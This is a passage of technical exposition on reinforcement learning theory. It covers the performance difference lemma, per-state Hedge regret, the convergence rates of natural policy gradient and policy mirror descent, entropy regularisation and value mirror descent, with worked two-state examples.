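2. The value $V^{\pi'}(s_0)$ is the expected sum of the discounted rewards on this path. Adding step 1 gives
$$V^{\pi'}(s_0)-V^\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{h=0}^\infty\gamma^h\big(r(s_h,a_h)+\gamma V^\pi(s_{h+1})-V^\pi(s_h)\big)\Big].$$

3. Given $s_h$ and $a_h$, the expected value of $r(s_h,a_h)+\gamma V^\pi(s_{h+1})$ is $Q^\pi(s_h,a_h)$. Each bracket therefore averages to the advantage $A^\pi(s_h,a_h)$.

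4. The expected discounted number of visits to a state $s$ is $d^{\pi'}(s)/(1-\gamma)$. Grouping the steps by state and averaging over the starting states gives the lemma.

The lemma can also be understood by switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ one step at a time. Suppose an agent follows $\pi'$ for $n$ steps and $\pi$ from then on. Following $\pi'$ for one more step changes its expected total by $\gamma^n$ times the expected advantage of that step. Summing these changes from $n=0$ onwards gives the lemma.

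For episodes of fixed length, *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* proves the same identity one layer of states at a time. The gap at one layer, averaged over the states that $\pi'$ reaches, equals the gap at the next layer plus a term that depends on the Q-values. The identity has no factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ because the occupancies are probabilities. The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* also drop the factor in the discounted case by using weights that sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$ instead of 1.

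### An example with two states

Take $\gamma=0.5$ and an MDP with two actions, L and R.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 | R | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | L | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | R | 0 | 1 |

The uniform policy, which plays each action with probability ½, has value 0.325 in state 1 and 0.775 in state 2. The best policy plays R in state 1 and L in state 2. It earns 1 on every step after the first, so its value from state 1 is 1, which is 0.675 more than the uniform policy's.

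The lemma gives the same number. Under the uniform policy, R has a Q-value of $0.5\times0.775=0.3875$ in state 1, so its advantage is 0.0625. In state 2, L has a Q-value of 1.3875 and an advantage of 0.6125. The best policy is in state 1 for the first step and in state 2 for all later steps, so each state has a discounted weight of ½. Multiplying by $1/(1-\gamma)=2$ cancels these weights, and the total is $0.0625+0.6125=0.675$.

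The larger part can also be calculated step by step. Following the best policy for one step and the uniform policy afterwards gives an expected return of 0.3875, which is 0.0625 more than the uniform policy alone. Following the best policy for a second step adds 0.30625, and each further step adds half as much as the one before. The gains from the second step onward total 0.6125.

With the Q-values as rewards and a learning rate of 1, one Hedge step raises the probability of R in state 1 from 0.5 to 0.531 and the probability of L in state 2 from 0.5 to 0.773. The value from state 1 rises from 0.325 to 0.532, although each learner used only the two Q-values for its own state.

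### Adding up the rounds

To turn the lemma into a statement about regret, let $\pi'$ be the comparator $\pi^\star$, let $\pi$ be the policy $\pi_t$ of round $t$, and add up $T$ rounds:

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\big(V^{\pi^\star}(\rho)-V^{\pi_t}(\rho)\big)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi^\star}_\rho(s)\left[\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_a\big(\pi^\star(a\mid s)-\pi_t(a\mid s)\big)Q^{\pi_t}(s,a)\right].$$

The square bracket is the learner's regret at state $s$ against the comparator's choice there. Averaging this regret over the states the comparator visits and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives the cumulative regret. The regret against the best action in hindsight, $\mathrm{Regret}_T(s)$, is at least as large, so bounding it at every state also bounds the cumulative regret.

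In the example, each state's weight divided by $1-\gamma$ is 1, so each state's contribution below equals its learner's regret. Hedge runs at both states with learning rate 1.

| Round | Probability of R in state 1 | Probability of L in state 2 | Gap from state 1 | Contribution of state 1 | Contribution of state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.6750 | 0.0625 | 0.6125 |
| 2 | 0.531 | 0.773 | 0.4675 | 0.1467 | 0.3208 |
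| 3 | 0.608 | 0.933 | 0.2726 | 0.1702 | 0.1024 |
| 4 | 0.705 | 0.985 | 0.1579 | 0.1343 | 0.0236 |

After four rounds, the two learners' regrets are 0.514 and 1.059, which add up to the cumulative regret of 1.573. State 1's contribution grows at first, even though its learner is moving toward the better action, because staying in state 1 adds more regret as play in state 2 improves.

Since Q-values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, Hedge's regret bound gives at most $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{T\ln A/2}$ at every state. The comparator's weights sum to one, so

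$$\sum_{t=1}^T\big(V^{\pi^\star}(\rho)-V^{\pi_t}(\rho)\big)\le\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{T\ln A}{2}}.$$

The number of states does not appear in the bound. Wei's *Approximate Policy Iteration and Policy-Based Learning Methods* gives a bound for the same algorithm that holds for every starting distribution. This is possible because the updates use only Q-values, and the starting distribution is used only in the analysis.

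The bound is loose when rewards are fixed. With $\gamma=0.9$ and ten actions, it guarantees an average gap of 0.1 only after about 1.15 million rounds, whereas the sharper analysis of natural policy gradient needs 2,000. But the regret argument is easy to reuse. In *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025), for example, an agent learns from preferences, and the decomposition reduces its problem to a linear one at each state, where a learner keeps a distribution over pairs. *Improved Regret in Adversarial MDPs via Model-Free Self-Normalized Policy Optimization* (2026) starts its regret decomposition from the same lemma.

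### Why the comparator's visits matter

The weights $d^{\pi^\star}_\rho(s)$ do not depend on $t$, because the comparator and the transitions stay the same, so the sum over rounds can move inside the sum over states. If the weights changed between rounds, small regret at a state would not guarantee small weighted regret. Suppose a learner does worse than the comparator's action by 1 in one round and better by 1 in the next, so its regret is zero. If the state's weight were 0.9 in the first round and 0.1 in the second, the weighted regret would be 0.8.

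Running the algorithm doesn't require knowing the weights, because each learner keeps its own regret low and any weighted average of low regrets is also low.

Swapping the two policies in the lemma gives another correct formula for the gap, which uses the comparator's Q-values and weights each state by how often the learner visits it. The Q-values would then be fixed, but the weights would change from round to round. The learners would also need the optimal Q-values, which are usually unknown until the problem is solved.

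Fixed weights also let the proof work without concavity. The proof for online gradient descent used the fact that a concave function lies below its tangents, but the value of a policy can rise above its tangent, as the two-state example shows. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the derivative of the value with respect to $\pi(a\mid s)$ is $d^\pi_\rho(s)Q^\pi(s,a)/(1-\gamma)$, so the tangent weights each state by the current policy's occupancy. Starting from state 1, the uniform policy has occupancy ¾ in state 1 and ¼ in state 2. The tangent at the uniform policy therefore predicts a gain of $2\times(0.75\times0.0625+0.25\times0.6125)=0.4$ from switching to the best policy, but the true gain is 0.675.

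The lemma replaces the tangent inequality with an exact equality, and its terms are linear for fixed Q-values, which is all that Hedge requires. The lemma works even at the flat point $x=y=0$ of the earlier MDP, in which an agent either continues or quits. There it gives the full gap of 1, which comes entirely from the second state, a state that the comparator reaches but the quitting policy never does.

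### Rewards that depend on the learners

In each round, the learners first fix their probabilities, which make up the policy $\pi_t$, and the policy then determines the Q-values. The argument is therefore not circular, even though each learner's rewards depend on the policy that the learners produce. Hedge's bound applies to these rewards because it holds for any sequence of rewards.

The Q-values at a state can depend on that state's current action probabilities, since the agent may return to it. This is not a problem, because regret is defined using the expected reward under the learner's probabilities, and no random draw has to stay hidden from an opponent.

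Sometimes this dependence temporarily moves a learner in the wrong direction. Suppose the agent in the two-state example starts with probability 0.05 on L in state 2 and ½ on each action in state 1. Both states then have value 0.1. In state 1, L has Q-value 0.15 and R has 0.05, because moving to state 2 gains little while the agent plays so badly there. The learner in state 1 therefore shifts towards L and turns back to R only after play in state 2 has improved. A regret bound covers this reversal, unlike a guarantee for fixed rewards.

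### What low regret at one state does not promise

Per-state regret evaluates the comparator using the learner's Q-values. It measures how much better the agent would do by taking the comparator's action once and then returning to its own policy. This is different from how much better it would do by following the comparator at every step.

A state's learner can therefore have no regret while the agent does very badly. Suppose the learner in state 2 always plays R and the learner in state 1 always plays L. The value from state 1 is then 0.2, a fifth of the optimum. State 1's learner still has no regret, because L has a Q-value of 0.2 there and R has a Q-value of 0.05. By the lemma, the shortfall of 0.8 is the sum of 0.95 from state 2 and −0.15 from state 1, where the comparator's action has a lower Q-value than the learner's.

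Regret has to be low at every state the comparator visits, and these may include states that the agent never reaches. In this example, an agent that starts in state 1 never reaches state 2. If the agent knows the model, it can still compute Q-values for state 2 and use them to update the learner there, but an agent that learns from experience has to explore first.

### The work of Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour

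The idea of one learner per state comes from research on rewards that change. *Experts in a Markov Decision Process* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2004) studies an agent that acts in one long run without discounting or restarts. The agent knows the transition probabilities. After each step it sees the entire reward function for that step, but the next step's reward function may be completely different. The longer journal version (Even-Dar et al., 2009) gives the example of a shop manager who can model demand for a product while its price and storage cost change unpredictably.

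An obvious approach is to treat every deterministic policy as one action of a single large experts algorithm. But there are $A^S$ such policies, about 1.1 trillion with 20 states and four actions, and the regret bound grows as $\sqrt S$. One learner per state needs to store only 80 probabilities. The algorithm of Even-Dar and colleagues, called MDP-E, repeats four steps:

1. Combine the learners' probabilities into a policy $\pi_t$ and act on it.
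2. Observe the reward function $r_t$.
3. Compute the Q-values of $\pi_t$ as if $r_t$ would never change.
4. Give each learner the Q-values of its own state as rewards.

Without discounting, total reward would grow forever, so here a Q-value is the expected total of each reward minus the policy's long-run average reward. To keep this total finite, Even-Dar and colleagues assume that every policy forgets its starting point at a minimum speed. Let $P^\pi$ be the transition matrix under policy $\pi$. There must be a mixing time $\tau\ge1$ such that for any two distributions $d$ and $d'$ over states,

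$$\|dP^\pi-d'P^\pi\|_1\le e^{-1/\tau}\|d-d'\|_1.$$

With $\tau=5$, for example, the difference shrinks by at least 18% per step. Q-values are then at most $3\tau$.

The first part of their proof ignores the agent's current state and scores each policy by its long-run average reward. A version of the performance difference lemma holds for these averages, without the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ and with the comparator's long-run state distribution as weights. This distribution depends on the transitions but not on the rewards, so it stays fixed as the rewards change. The gap in average reward again reduces to per-state regret.

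The second part accounts for the fact that the agent's current state depends on its past policies. No-regret learners change slowly, so the policy of $k$ steps ago differs from the current one by about $k\sqrt{\ln A/t}$ at most, up to a constant. Its influence on the current state also fades like $e^{-k/\tau}$. Adding up $k\,e^{-k/\tau}$ over all past steps gives about $\tau^2$. The final bound on the agent's average shortfall per step against the best stationary policy is

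$$4\tau^2\sqrt{\frac{\ln A}{T}}+\sqrt{\frac{3\tau\ln A}{T}}+\frac{4\tau}{T}.$$

The middle term rests on the assumption that regret grows as the square root of the range of the rewards. This cannot be right, because multiplying all rewards by a constant multiplies regret by the same constant. Hedge's bound instead gives a middle term of order $\tau\sqrt{\ln A/T}$. The overall order does not change, since the first term is larger. With $\tau=5$, ten actions and a million steps, the first term is about 0.15, which is a weak guarantee for rewards between 0 and 1, although it holds for any number of states.

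Later work kept this two-part structure. *Relax but stay in control* (Guan, Raginsky and Willett, 2018) derives MDP-E from a general recipe, in which one term bounds the regret of a problem without states and another accounts for the error of treating the state distribution as settled. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári, 2013) uses a similar split when the transitions change as well. The 2004 paper had argued that this case is computationally hard, but Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues found gaps in the proof. The proof assumes that the learner picks a complete deterministic policy before seeing the current state, which an online algorithm does not have to do.

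### From average regret to one policy

With fixed rewards, the aim is usually to find a single good policy, but a regret bound covers a sequence of policies. Dividing cumulative regret by $T$ gives the average gap between these policies and the optimal one. If the agent picks one of the $T$ policies at random and keeps using it, its expected gap equals this average. Because no gap is negative, at most half of the policies can have a gap more than twice the average. If seven policies are drawn at random, the probability that at least one has a gap of at most twice the average is therefore above 99%.

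The agent has to draw the policy once, at the start of a run. Averaging the policies' action probabilities in each state instead can be much worse. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions in a row, each to go on or quit, and gets a reward of 1 only if it goes on every time. One policy always goes on and another always quits. Choosing one of them at the start with equal probability gives an expected reward of ½. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that goes on with probability ½ at each decision, so its expected reward is only 1/1,024. Averaging the policies' *occupancy measures* preserves the average value, because value is linear in occupancy.

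The agent can also choose the best policy of the sequence, whose gap is at most the average gap. This requires comparing the policies' values. Agarwal and colleagues do not consider this a serious limitation, since the runs an agent collects to estimate its gradients can also be used to estimate each policy's value. If every estimate is within 0.01 of the true value, the policy with the highest estimate is at most 0.02 worse than the best policy in the sequence.

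Most people would keep the last policy, but a bound for it needs an extra argument, such as a proof that the value never falls from one round to the next.

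## Why does natural policy gradient reach an optimal policy, and how fast?

Natural policy gradient (NPG) reaches an optimal policy because, in its simplest form, it is equivalent to running one online learner per state. With a separate softmax parameter for every state-action pair, each NPG update is a Hedge update at every state, so the regret bounds apply directly. When rewards are fixed, each update also raises the policy's value. Using this in the regret proof improves the rate from $1/\sqrt T$ to $1/T$ and extends the guarantee to the last policy.

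### From the natural gradient to Hedge

Ordinary gradient ascent measures a step by how far the parameters $\theta$ move, but equal moves can have very different effects. With two actions and a softmax policy, raising one parameter from 0 to 1 while the other stays at 0 raises that action's probability by 0.23. Raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004. NPG, which Sham Kakade introduced in 2001, instead measures a step by its effect on the action probabilities, using the Fisher information matrix

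$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_\theta}_\rho,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)^\top\big].$$

For a small parameter change $\delta$, the number $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$ approximates the average KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities. With step size $\alpha$ and pseudoinverse $F^\dagger$, the NPG update is $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha F(\theta)^\dagger\nabla_\theta V^{\pi_\theta}(\rho)$.

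The matrix has $SA$ rows, but nobody has to invert it. Agarwal and colleagues use the fact that $F^\dagger\nabla V$ equals $w/(1-\gamma)$, where $w$ gives the best least-squares fit of $w\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ to the advantages. For the tabular softmax,

$$w\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=w_{s,a}-\sum_b\pi_\theta(b\mid s)\,w_{s,b}.$$

If $w$ is the vector of advantages itself, the last sum is zero and the fit is exact. (Any other exact fit differs by a constant at each state, which cancels in the softmax.) The update therefore adds $\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}A^{\pi_t}(s,a)$ to each parameter, and the policy becomes

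$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_t(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta A^{\pi_t}(s,a)}}{Z_t(s)},\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma},\qquad Z_t(s)=\sum_b\pi_t(b\mid s)\,e^{\eta A^{\pi_t}(s,b)}.$$

This is Hedge with learning rate $\eta$. Using advantages instead of Q-values makes no difference, because the two differ by the same amount for every action in a state. Agarwal and colleagues use a step size $\alpha = (1-\gamma)\eta$, so with $\gamma=0.9$ their 0.023 corresponds to $\eta=0.23$. Step sizes below are values of $\eta$.

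The occupancy measure no longer appears in the update, because a fit that is exact at every state stays exact however the states are weighted. The agent learns as fast at a state it rarely visits as at any other, provided it knows the advantages there. Restricted policy classes lose this property because they may be unable to fit the advantages exactly.

### The generic guarantee

The earlier bound for one Hedge learner per state applies directly to NPG. The average gap falls like $1/\sqrt T$, so halving it takes four times as many updates. The earlier example with $\gamma=0.9$ and ten actions needed 1.15 million updates for an average gap of 0.1, and the bound uses a learning rate of only 0.0004 there. Hedge needs such small steps against an adversary, who could reverse the rewards after any large move. The bound also does not limit the gap of the last policy.

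### The proof of the 1/T rate

Agarwal and colleagues' Theorem 16 starts from the same identity as the Hedge proof. For every distribution $q$ over the actions at state $s$,

$$\eta\sum_a q(a)A^{\pi_t}(s,a)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_t)-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{t+1})+\ln Z_t(s),$$

where $\pi_t$ and $\pi_{t+1}$ stand for the action probabilities at $s$. Let $\pi_1$ be the uniform policy.

1. *No update lowers the value.* Setting $q=\pi_t$ makes the left side zero, so $\ln Z_t(s)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_{t+1})\ge0$. Setting $q=\pi_{t+1}$ then gives
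$$\eta\sum_a\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)A^{\pi_t}(s,a)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,\pi_t)+\ln Z_t(s)\ge\ln Z_t(s)\ge0.$$
The new policy's actions thus have a nonnegative average advantage at every state. By the performance difference lemma, its value is at least as high as the old policy's from every state.

2. *The improvement bounds the normaliser.* A run that starts in $s$ has an occupancy of at least $1-\gamma$ at $s$, because the first step alone contributes that much. Keeping only this state's term in the performance difference lemma gives
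$$V^{\pi_{t+1}}(s)-V^{\pi_t}(s)\ge\sum_a\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)A^{\pi_t}(s,a)\ge\frac{\ln Z_t(s)}{\eta}.$$

3. *Compare with the optimal policy.* Set $q=\pi^\star(\cdot\mid s)$ in the identity, average over the states that $\pi^\star$ visits and apply the performance difference lemma:
$$V^{\pi^\star}(\rho)-V^{\pi_t}(\rho)=\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi^\star}_\rho}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\,\|\,\pi_t)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\,\|\,\pi_{t+1})+\ln Z_t(s)\big].$$

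4. *Add up the rounds.* The KL terms telescope and leave at most $\ln A$. By step 2, the normalisers contribute at most $\eta$ times the total rise in value, which also telescopes and cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. Hence
$$\sum_{t=1}^T\big(V^{\pi^\star}(\rho)-V^{\pi_t}(\rho)\big)\le\frac{\ln A}{(1-\gamma)\eta}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

5. *Pass to the last policy.* Since the value never falls, the last gap is no larger than the average gap:
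$$V^{\pi^\star}(\rho)-V^{\pi_{T+1}}(\rho)\le\frac{\ln A}{(1-\gamma)\eta T}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2T}.$$

In Agarwal and colleagues' units, the first term is $\ln A/(\alpha T)$. If $\eta\ge(1-\gamma)\ln A$, the first term is no larger than the second, and reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ updates. The earlier figure of 2,000 updates comes from this bound, compared with 1.15 million from the generic bound.

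Monotone improvement is the only ingredient missing from the generic Hedge proof. That proof bounds $\ln Z_t$ by a fixed amount in every round, and these bounds sum to a term proportional to $\eta T$. In an MDP with fixed rewards, a large $\ln Z_t$ also means a large rise in value, and the value can rise only by a limited amount. In the earlier two-state example with $\eta=1$, $\ln Z_t$ at the first update is 0.002 in state 1 and 0.177 in state 2, and the values rise by 0.207 and 0.583 respectively.

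Step 4 therefore bounds cumulative regret by a constant. With $\gamma=0.9$, ten actions and $\eta=0.23$, the gaps of all the policies sum to at most 200, however long the algorithm runs. The learning rate has no upper limit, and increasing it only shrinks the first term of the bound.

Step 2 fails if the rewards change between rounds. A policy that improves under one round's rewards may do badly under the next round's, so the gains no longer telescope. Errors in the advantages can also make the value fall.

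### Other penalties give the same rate

Policy mirror descent replaces the KL penalty with any Bregman divergence:

$$\pi_{t+1}(\cdot\mid s)=\arg\max_p\big\{\eta_t\langle Q^{\pi_t}(s,\cdot),p\rangle-B_\psi(p;\pi_t(\cdot\mid s))\big\}.$$

*On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (Xiao, 2022) derives this update from the gradient of the value, which weights each state by its occupancy. The penalty is weighted by the same occupancy, so the two weights cancel and each state can again be updated independently.

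Xiao proves the $1/T$ bound for the whole family, with the initial divergence from the optimal policy in place of $\ln A$. The proof replaces the exact KL identity with an inequality that holds for every Bregman divergence, and is otherwise the same. Using squared distance as the penalty gives a method called projected Q-ascent, for which the initial divergence is at most 1. A step size of $1-\gamma$ is then enough for the bound of $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ updates.

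An instability term normally makes gradient descent's regret bound grow faster with the number of actions than Hedge's. Here, the improvement in value offsets that term, so the two methods have essentially the same guarantee.

### Large steps and policy iteration

The definition of the update shows directly what a larger step does. Since $\pi_{t+1}$ maximises the penalised reward, it does at least as well on it as a greedy distribution $g$ that puts all its probability on an action with the highest Q-value. Therefore

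$$\sum_a\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)Q^{\pi_t}(s,a)\ge\max_aQ^{\pi_t}(s,a)-\frac{B_\psi(g;\pi_t(\cdot\mid s))}{\eta_t}.$$

For NPG, the divergence is $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the current probability of the greedy action. If the policy starts uniform over ten actions, a step size of 0.23 only guarantees a shortfall below 10, which is vacuous when $\gamma=0.9$, while a step size of 230 guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.01. As the step size goes to infinity, the update becomes the greedy step of policy iteration, which multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$ per iteration. This is called linear convergence, and it is eventually faster than any $1/T$ rate.

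A constant large step does not guarantee this factor. Suppose one action's Q-value is 1 higher than another's. An update with $\eta=230$ reduces the odds of the second action by a factor of $e^{230}$. If the second action later turns out to be better, $\ln(1/p)$ is at least 230 and the possible shortfall is 1 again. Step sizes that keep growing can undo such mistakes quickly.

Xiao proves linear convergence for the simple schedule $\eta_{t+1}=\eta_t/\gamma$. The rate depends on a mismatch coefficient $C=\max_s d^{\pi^\star}_\rho(s)/\rho(s)$, which is large when the optimal policy spends much of its time in states where runs rarely start. With a large enough first step, the number of updates is at most

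$$\frac{C}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}.$$

If every run starts in the same state and the optimal policy then moves to other states, $C$ is infinite and this bound is vacuous, but the $1/T$ bound still holds.

*Optimal Convergence Rate for Exact Policy Mirror Descent* (Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini, 2023) removes the coefficient by choosing each step size according to the current policy. After $k$ updates, the gap is at most $2\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$ from every starting state. The paper also proves that no policy mirror descent method can improve on the factor $\gamma$ in early iterations, and that reaching it requires step sizes that adapt to the policy. This lower bound cannot hold for all iterations, because policy iteration finds an exactly optimal policy after finitely many steps.

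| Guarantee for error 0.1, with γ = 0.9 and 10 actions | Step size | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge regret bound | 0.0004 | 1.15 million |
| Agarwal and colleagues | at least 0.23 | 2,000 |
| Xiao, with C = 20 | grows by 11% per update | 1,060 |
| Xiao, with C = 1 | grows by 11% per update | 53 |
| Johnson and colleagues | adapts to the policy | 51 |

All these numbers are based on exact Q-values. In that case, there is little reason to prefer NPG to policy iteration. Johnson and colleagues motivate the softer updates by arguing that policy iteration is unstable when the values contain errors.

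Similar rates hold when the objective is long-run average reward. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) proves linear convergence in this setting, whereas earlier work on NPG had a $1/T$ rate.

### Entropy regularisation

Another way to get linear convergence is to change the problem. Entropy regularisation pays the agent a bonus of $\tau$ times the entropy of its action probabilities at every step, which favours random policies. Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, analyse NPG on this problem. Its update is

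$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_t(a\mid s)^{1-\eta\tau}\,e^{\eta Q_\tau^{\pi_t}(s,a)},$$

where $Q_\tau$ includes the future bonuses and $\eta$ is at most $1/\tau$. The exponent below 1 makes old updates fade, so an early mistake loses its influence geometrically. At the largest step size, the previous policy drops out of the formula altogether, and the update is known as soft policy iteration.

Cen and colleagues prove that the method reaches error $\varepsilon$ in on the order of $\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\eta\tau}\ln\frac1\varepsilon$ updates, up to logarithmic factors in the other quantities. With the largest step size, convergence becomes quadratic near the optimum, so each error is on the order of the square of the previous one.

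These rates are for the *regularised* problem. Its optimal policy can lose up to $\tau\ln A/(1-\gamma)$ of ordinary value, the maximum total of the bonuses. Keeping this loss below 0.05 with $\gamma=0.9$ and ten actions requires a $\tau$ of about 0.002. The factor in front of the logarithm is then 10 at the largest step size, 500, but about 22,000 at a step size of 0.23, which is worse than the 2,000 updates of plain NPG. The fast rate therefore also depends on large steps when the bonus is small.

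### Faster convergence near the optimum

Khodadadian, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Linear convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Algorithm* that plain NPG with a constant step size also converges linearly in the limit. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) showed that convergence is linear throughout the run, but gave no explicit rate.

The limiting rate depends on the suboptimality gap $\Delta$, the smallest difference over all states between the optimal Q-value of an optimal action and that of the best suboptimal action. Once the Q-values are nearly right, each Hedge update multiplies the odds of a suboptimal action by at most about $e^{-\eta\Delta}$. According to *Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Learning* (2025), this factor is the exact asymptotic rate.

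In the two-state example, $\Delta$ is 0.4, which comes from state 1. With $\eta=1$, the value gap from state 1 is 0.0084 after ten updates and about 0.00015 after twenty. Each update multiplies the gap by about 0.67, which is $e^{-0.4}$. The $1/T$ theorem guarantees only that the gap is at most 0.54 after ten updates and 0.27 after twenty.

The two rates are compatible because $\Delta$ can be arbitrarily small. Suppose a problem has one decision and two actions whose rewards differ by $\Delta$. From a uniform start, the gap to the optimal value after $T$ updates is $\Delta/(1+e^{\eta\Delta T})$, which is about $0.27/(\eta T)$ when $\Delta=1/(\eta T)$. So for any $T>1/\eta$, some problem has a gap of order $1/T$, and with a constant step size, no guarantee that holds for every $\Delta$ can have a faster rate.

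### When the policy itself converges

A policy's value can converge while the policy keeps changing. If two actions are both optimal in some state, any split of probability between them is also optimal, so an algorithm could move among these policies indefinitely without losing value. This matters to anyone who wants to stop training and keep the policy, or continue training from it.

Li and Wei (2026), in *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods*, prove that such drift vanishes in the limit and the policies converge to a single optimal policy, even when infinitely many policies are optimal. They assume a finite discounted MDP, exact Q-values, any constant step size and an initial policy such as the uniform one. The regulariser must be a sum $\sum_a\psi(p(a))$ with a strictly convex $\psi$, and meet technical conditions that the common choices satisfy.

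Their argument relies on the fact that the policy converges if the value gaps of all the rounds have a finite sum. For NPG, let $a$ and $b$ be two optimal actions in the same state, and let $e_t$ be the largest value gap over all states in round $t$. The optimal Q-values of $a$ and $b$ are equal, so their current Q-values differ by at most $\gamma e_t$. One update therefore changes $\ln(\pi_t(a\mid s)/\pi_t(b\mid s))$ by at most $\eta\gamma e_t$. If the $e_t$ have a finite sum, this log ratio converges to a finite limit, and both actions keep positive probability.

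The proof of the $1/T$ rate is enough to meet the criterion, because step 4 bounds the sum of the gaps from any starting state by a constant. Li and Wei point out that the rate alone is too slow, since $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$ has no finite sum, and they derive sharper bounds near the optimum. These bounds are still useful because they also give the speed of convergence.

That speed depends on the slope $\psi'$. When the values are close to optimal, the gap between the slope at a best action's probability and the slope at a worse action's probability grows by at least about $\eta\Delta$ per update. For NPG the slope is a logarithm, so the worse action's probability falls exponentially but never reaches zero. For projected Q-ascent the slope is the probability itself, so the gap cannot exceed 1 and the worse action's probability must reach zero after finitely many updates.

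| Function ψ(x) | Value gap after T updates, near the optimum | Can it reach an exactly optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| x²/2 (projected Q-ascent) | zero from some point on | yes |
| x ln x (NPG) | about exp(−ηΔT) | no |
| −2√x (a Tsallis entropy) | order 1/T² | no |
| −√(1−x²) (Hellinger) | order 1/T² if some state has only one best action | only if every state has several best actions |
| x ln x + (1−x) ln(1−x) (Fermi–Dirac) | between about exp(−ηΔT) and exp(−ηΔT/2) | no |

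The NPG policy approaches its limit at about the same rate as its value approaches the optimum. For the Tsallis entropy in the table, the policy's guaranteed rate is only $1/T$ in states with several best actions.

The fast phase can start very late. Li and Wei's estimates apply once the value gap is below $\Delta/2$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\Delta=0.001$, the $1/T$ theorem guarantees a gap that small only after 400,000 updates, when the policy's value is already within 0.0005 of optimal.

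### Value mirror descent

Policy mirror descent must evaluate each new policy exactly before the next update. *Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (Jia and Lan, 2026) avoids this by keeping a running estimate $V_t$ of the optimal value. In terms of rewards, the estimate starts at zero. Each update computes $q_t(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V_t(s')$, takes a mirror descent step on $q_t$ at every state, and sets $V_{t+1}(s)$ to the new policy's average of $q_t(s,\cdot)$. The estimates never decrease and never exceed the true value of the current policy.

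With a constant step size, the error falls like $1/T$. Jia and Lan get linear convergence by increasing the step size after each epoch of about $4/(1-\gamma)$ updates, so that each epoch halves the error bound. For $\gamma=0.9$, seven epochs of 40 updates are enough to reduce the error to 0.1.

The larger steps weaken the guarantee on the policy. Jia and Lan's bound on the divergence $B_\psi(\pi^\star;\pi)$ at any state doubles with every epoch. For the KL divergence and ten actions, it reaches about 4,600 in this example. A second version of the algorithm restarts the policy from uniform in each epoch but keeps the value estimates. At each state, it accepts a new value and policy only if the value increased. This version still converges linearly, and the divergence stays below $2\ln A/(1-\gamma)$, or about 46 in this example.

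Jia and Lan want this bound so that learning can continue from a policy trained in a simulator, which is difficult if that policy gives the best action almost no probability. But a KL divergence of 46 allows the best action a probability of $e^{-46}$, or about $10^{-20}$. A near-optimal policy can't give the best action so little probability when that action is clearly better than the rest, but it can when several actions are almost equally good.

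A bounded divergence also does not imply that the policy converges. Jia and Lan prove convergence when the objective itself includes a strongly convex regulariser, such as an entropy bonus paired with the KL penalty. The regularised problem has only one optimal policy, and the divergence from it is of the same order as the value error.

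## Why does ordinary policy gradient need a different analysis?

Ordinary policy gradient learns fastest in the states that the current policy visits most, whereas the regret argument weights states by how often the optimal policy visits them. NPG avoids this conflict because its rescaling cancels the visit frequencies. For ordinary policy gradient, the usual proof instead shows that a policy with a small gradient is nearly optimal. The bounds depend on how well the starting distribution covers the states that the optimal policy visits.

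### The two gradients

The simplest version uses the action probabilities themselves as parameters. Let training runs start from a distribution $\mu$, which may differ from the distribution $\rho$ used to judge the final policy. The gradient is then

$$\frac{\partial V^\pi(\mu)}{\partial\pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d^\pi_\mu(s)\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

Projected policy gradient takes a step of size $\alpha$ along this gradient and projects back onto the set of distributions:

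$$\pi_{t+1}(\cdot\mid s)=\Pi\big(\pi_t(\cdot\mid s)+\eta_t(s)\,Q^{\pi_t}(s,\cdot)\big),\qquad \eta_t(s)=\frac{\alpha\,d^{\pi_t}_\mu(s)}{1-\gamma}.$$

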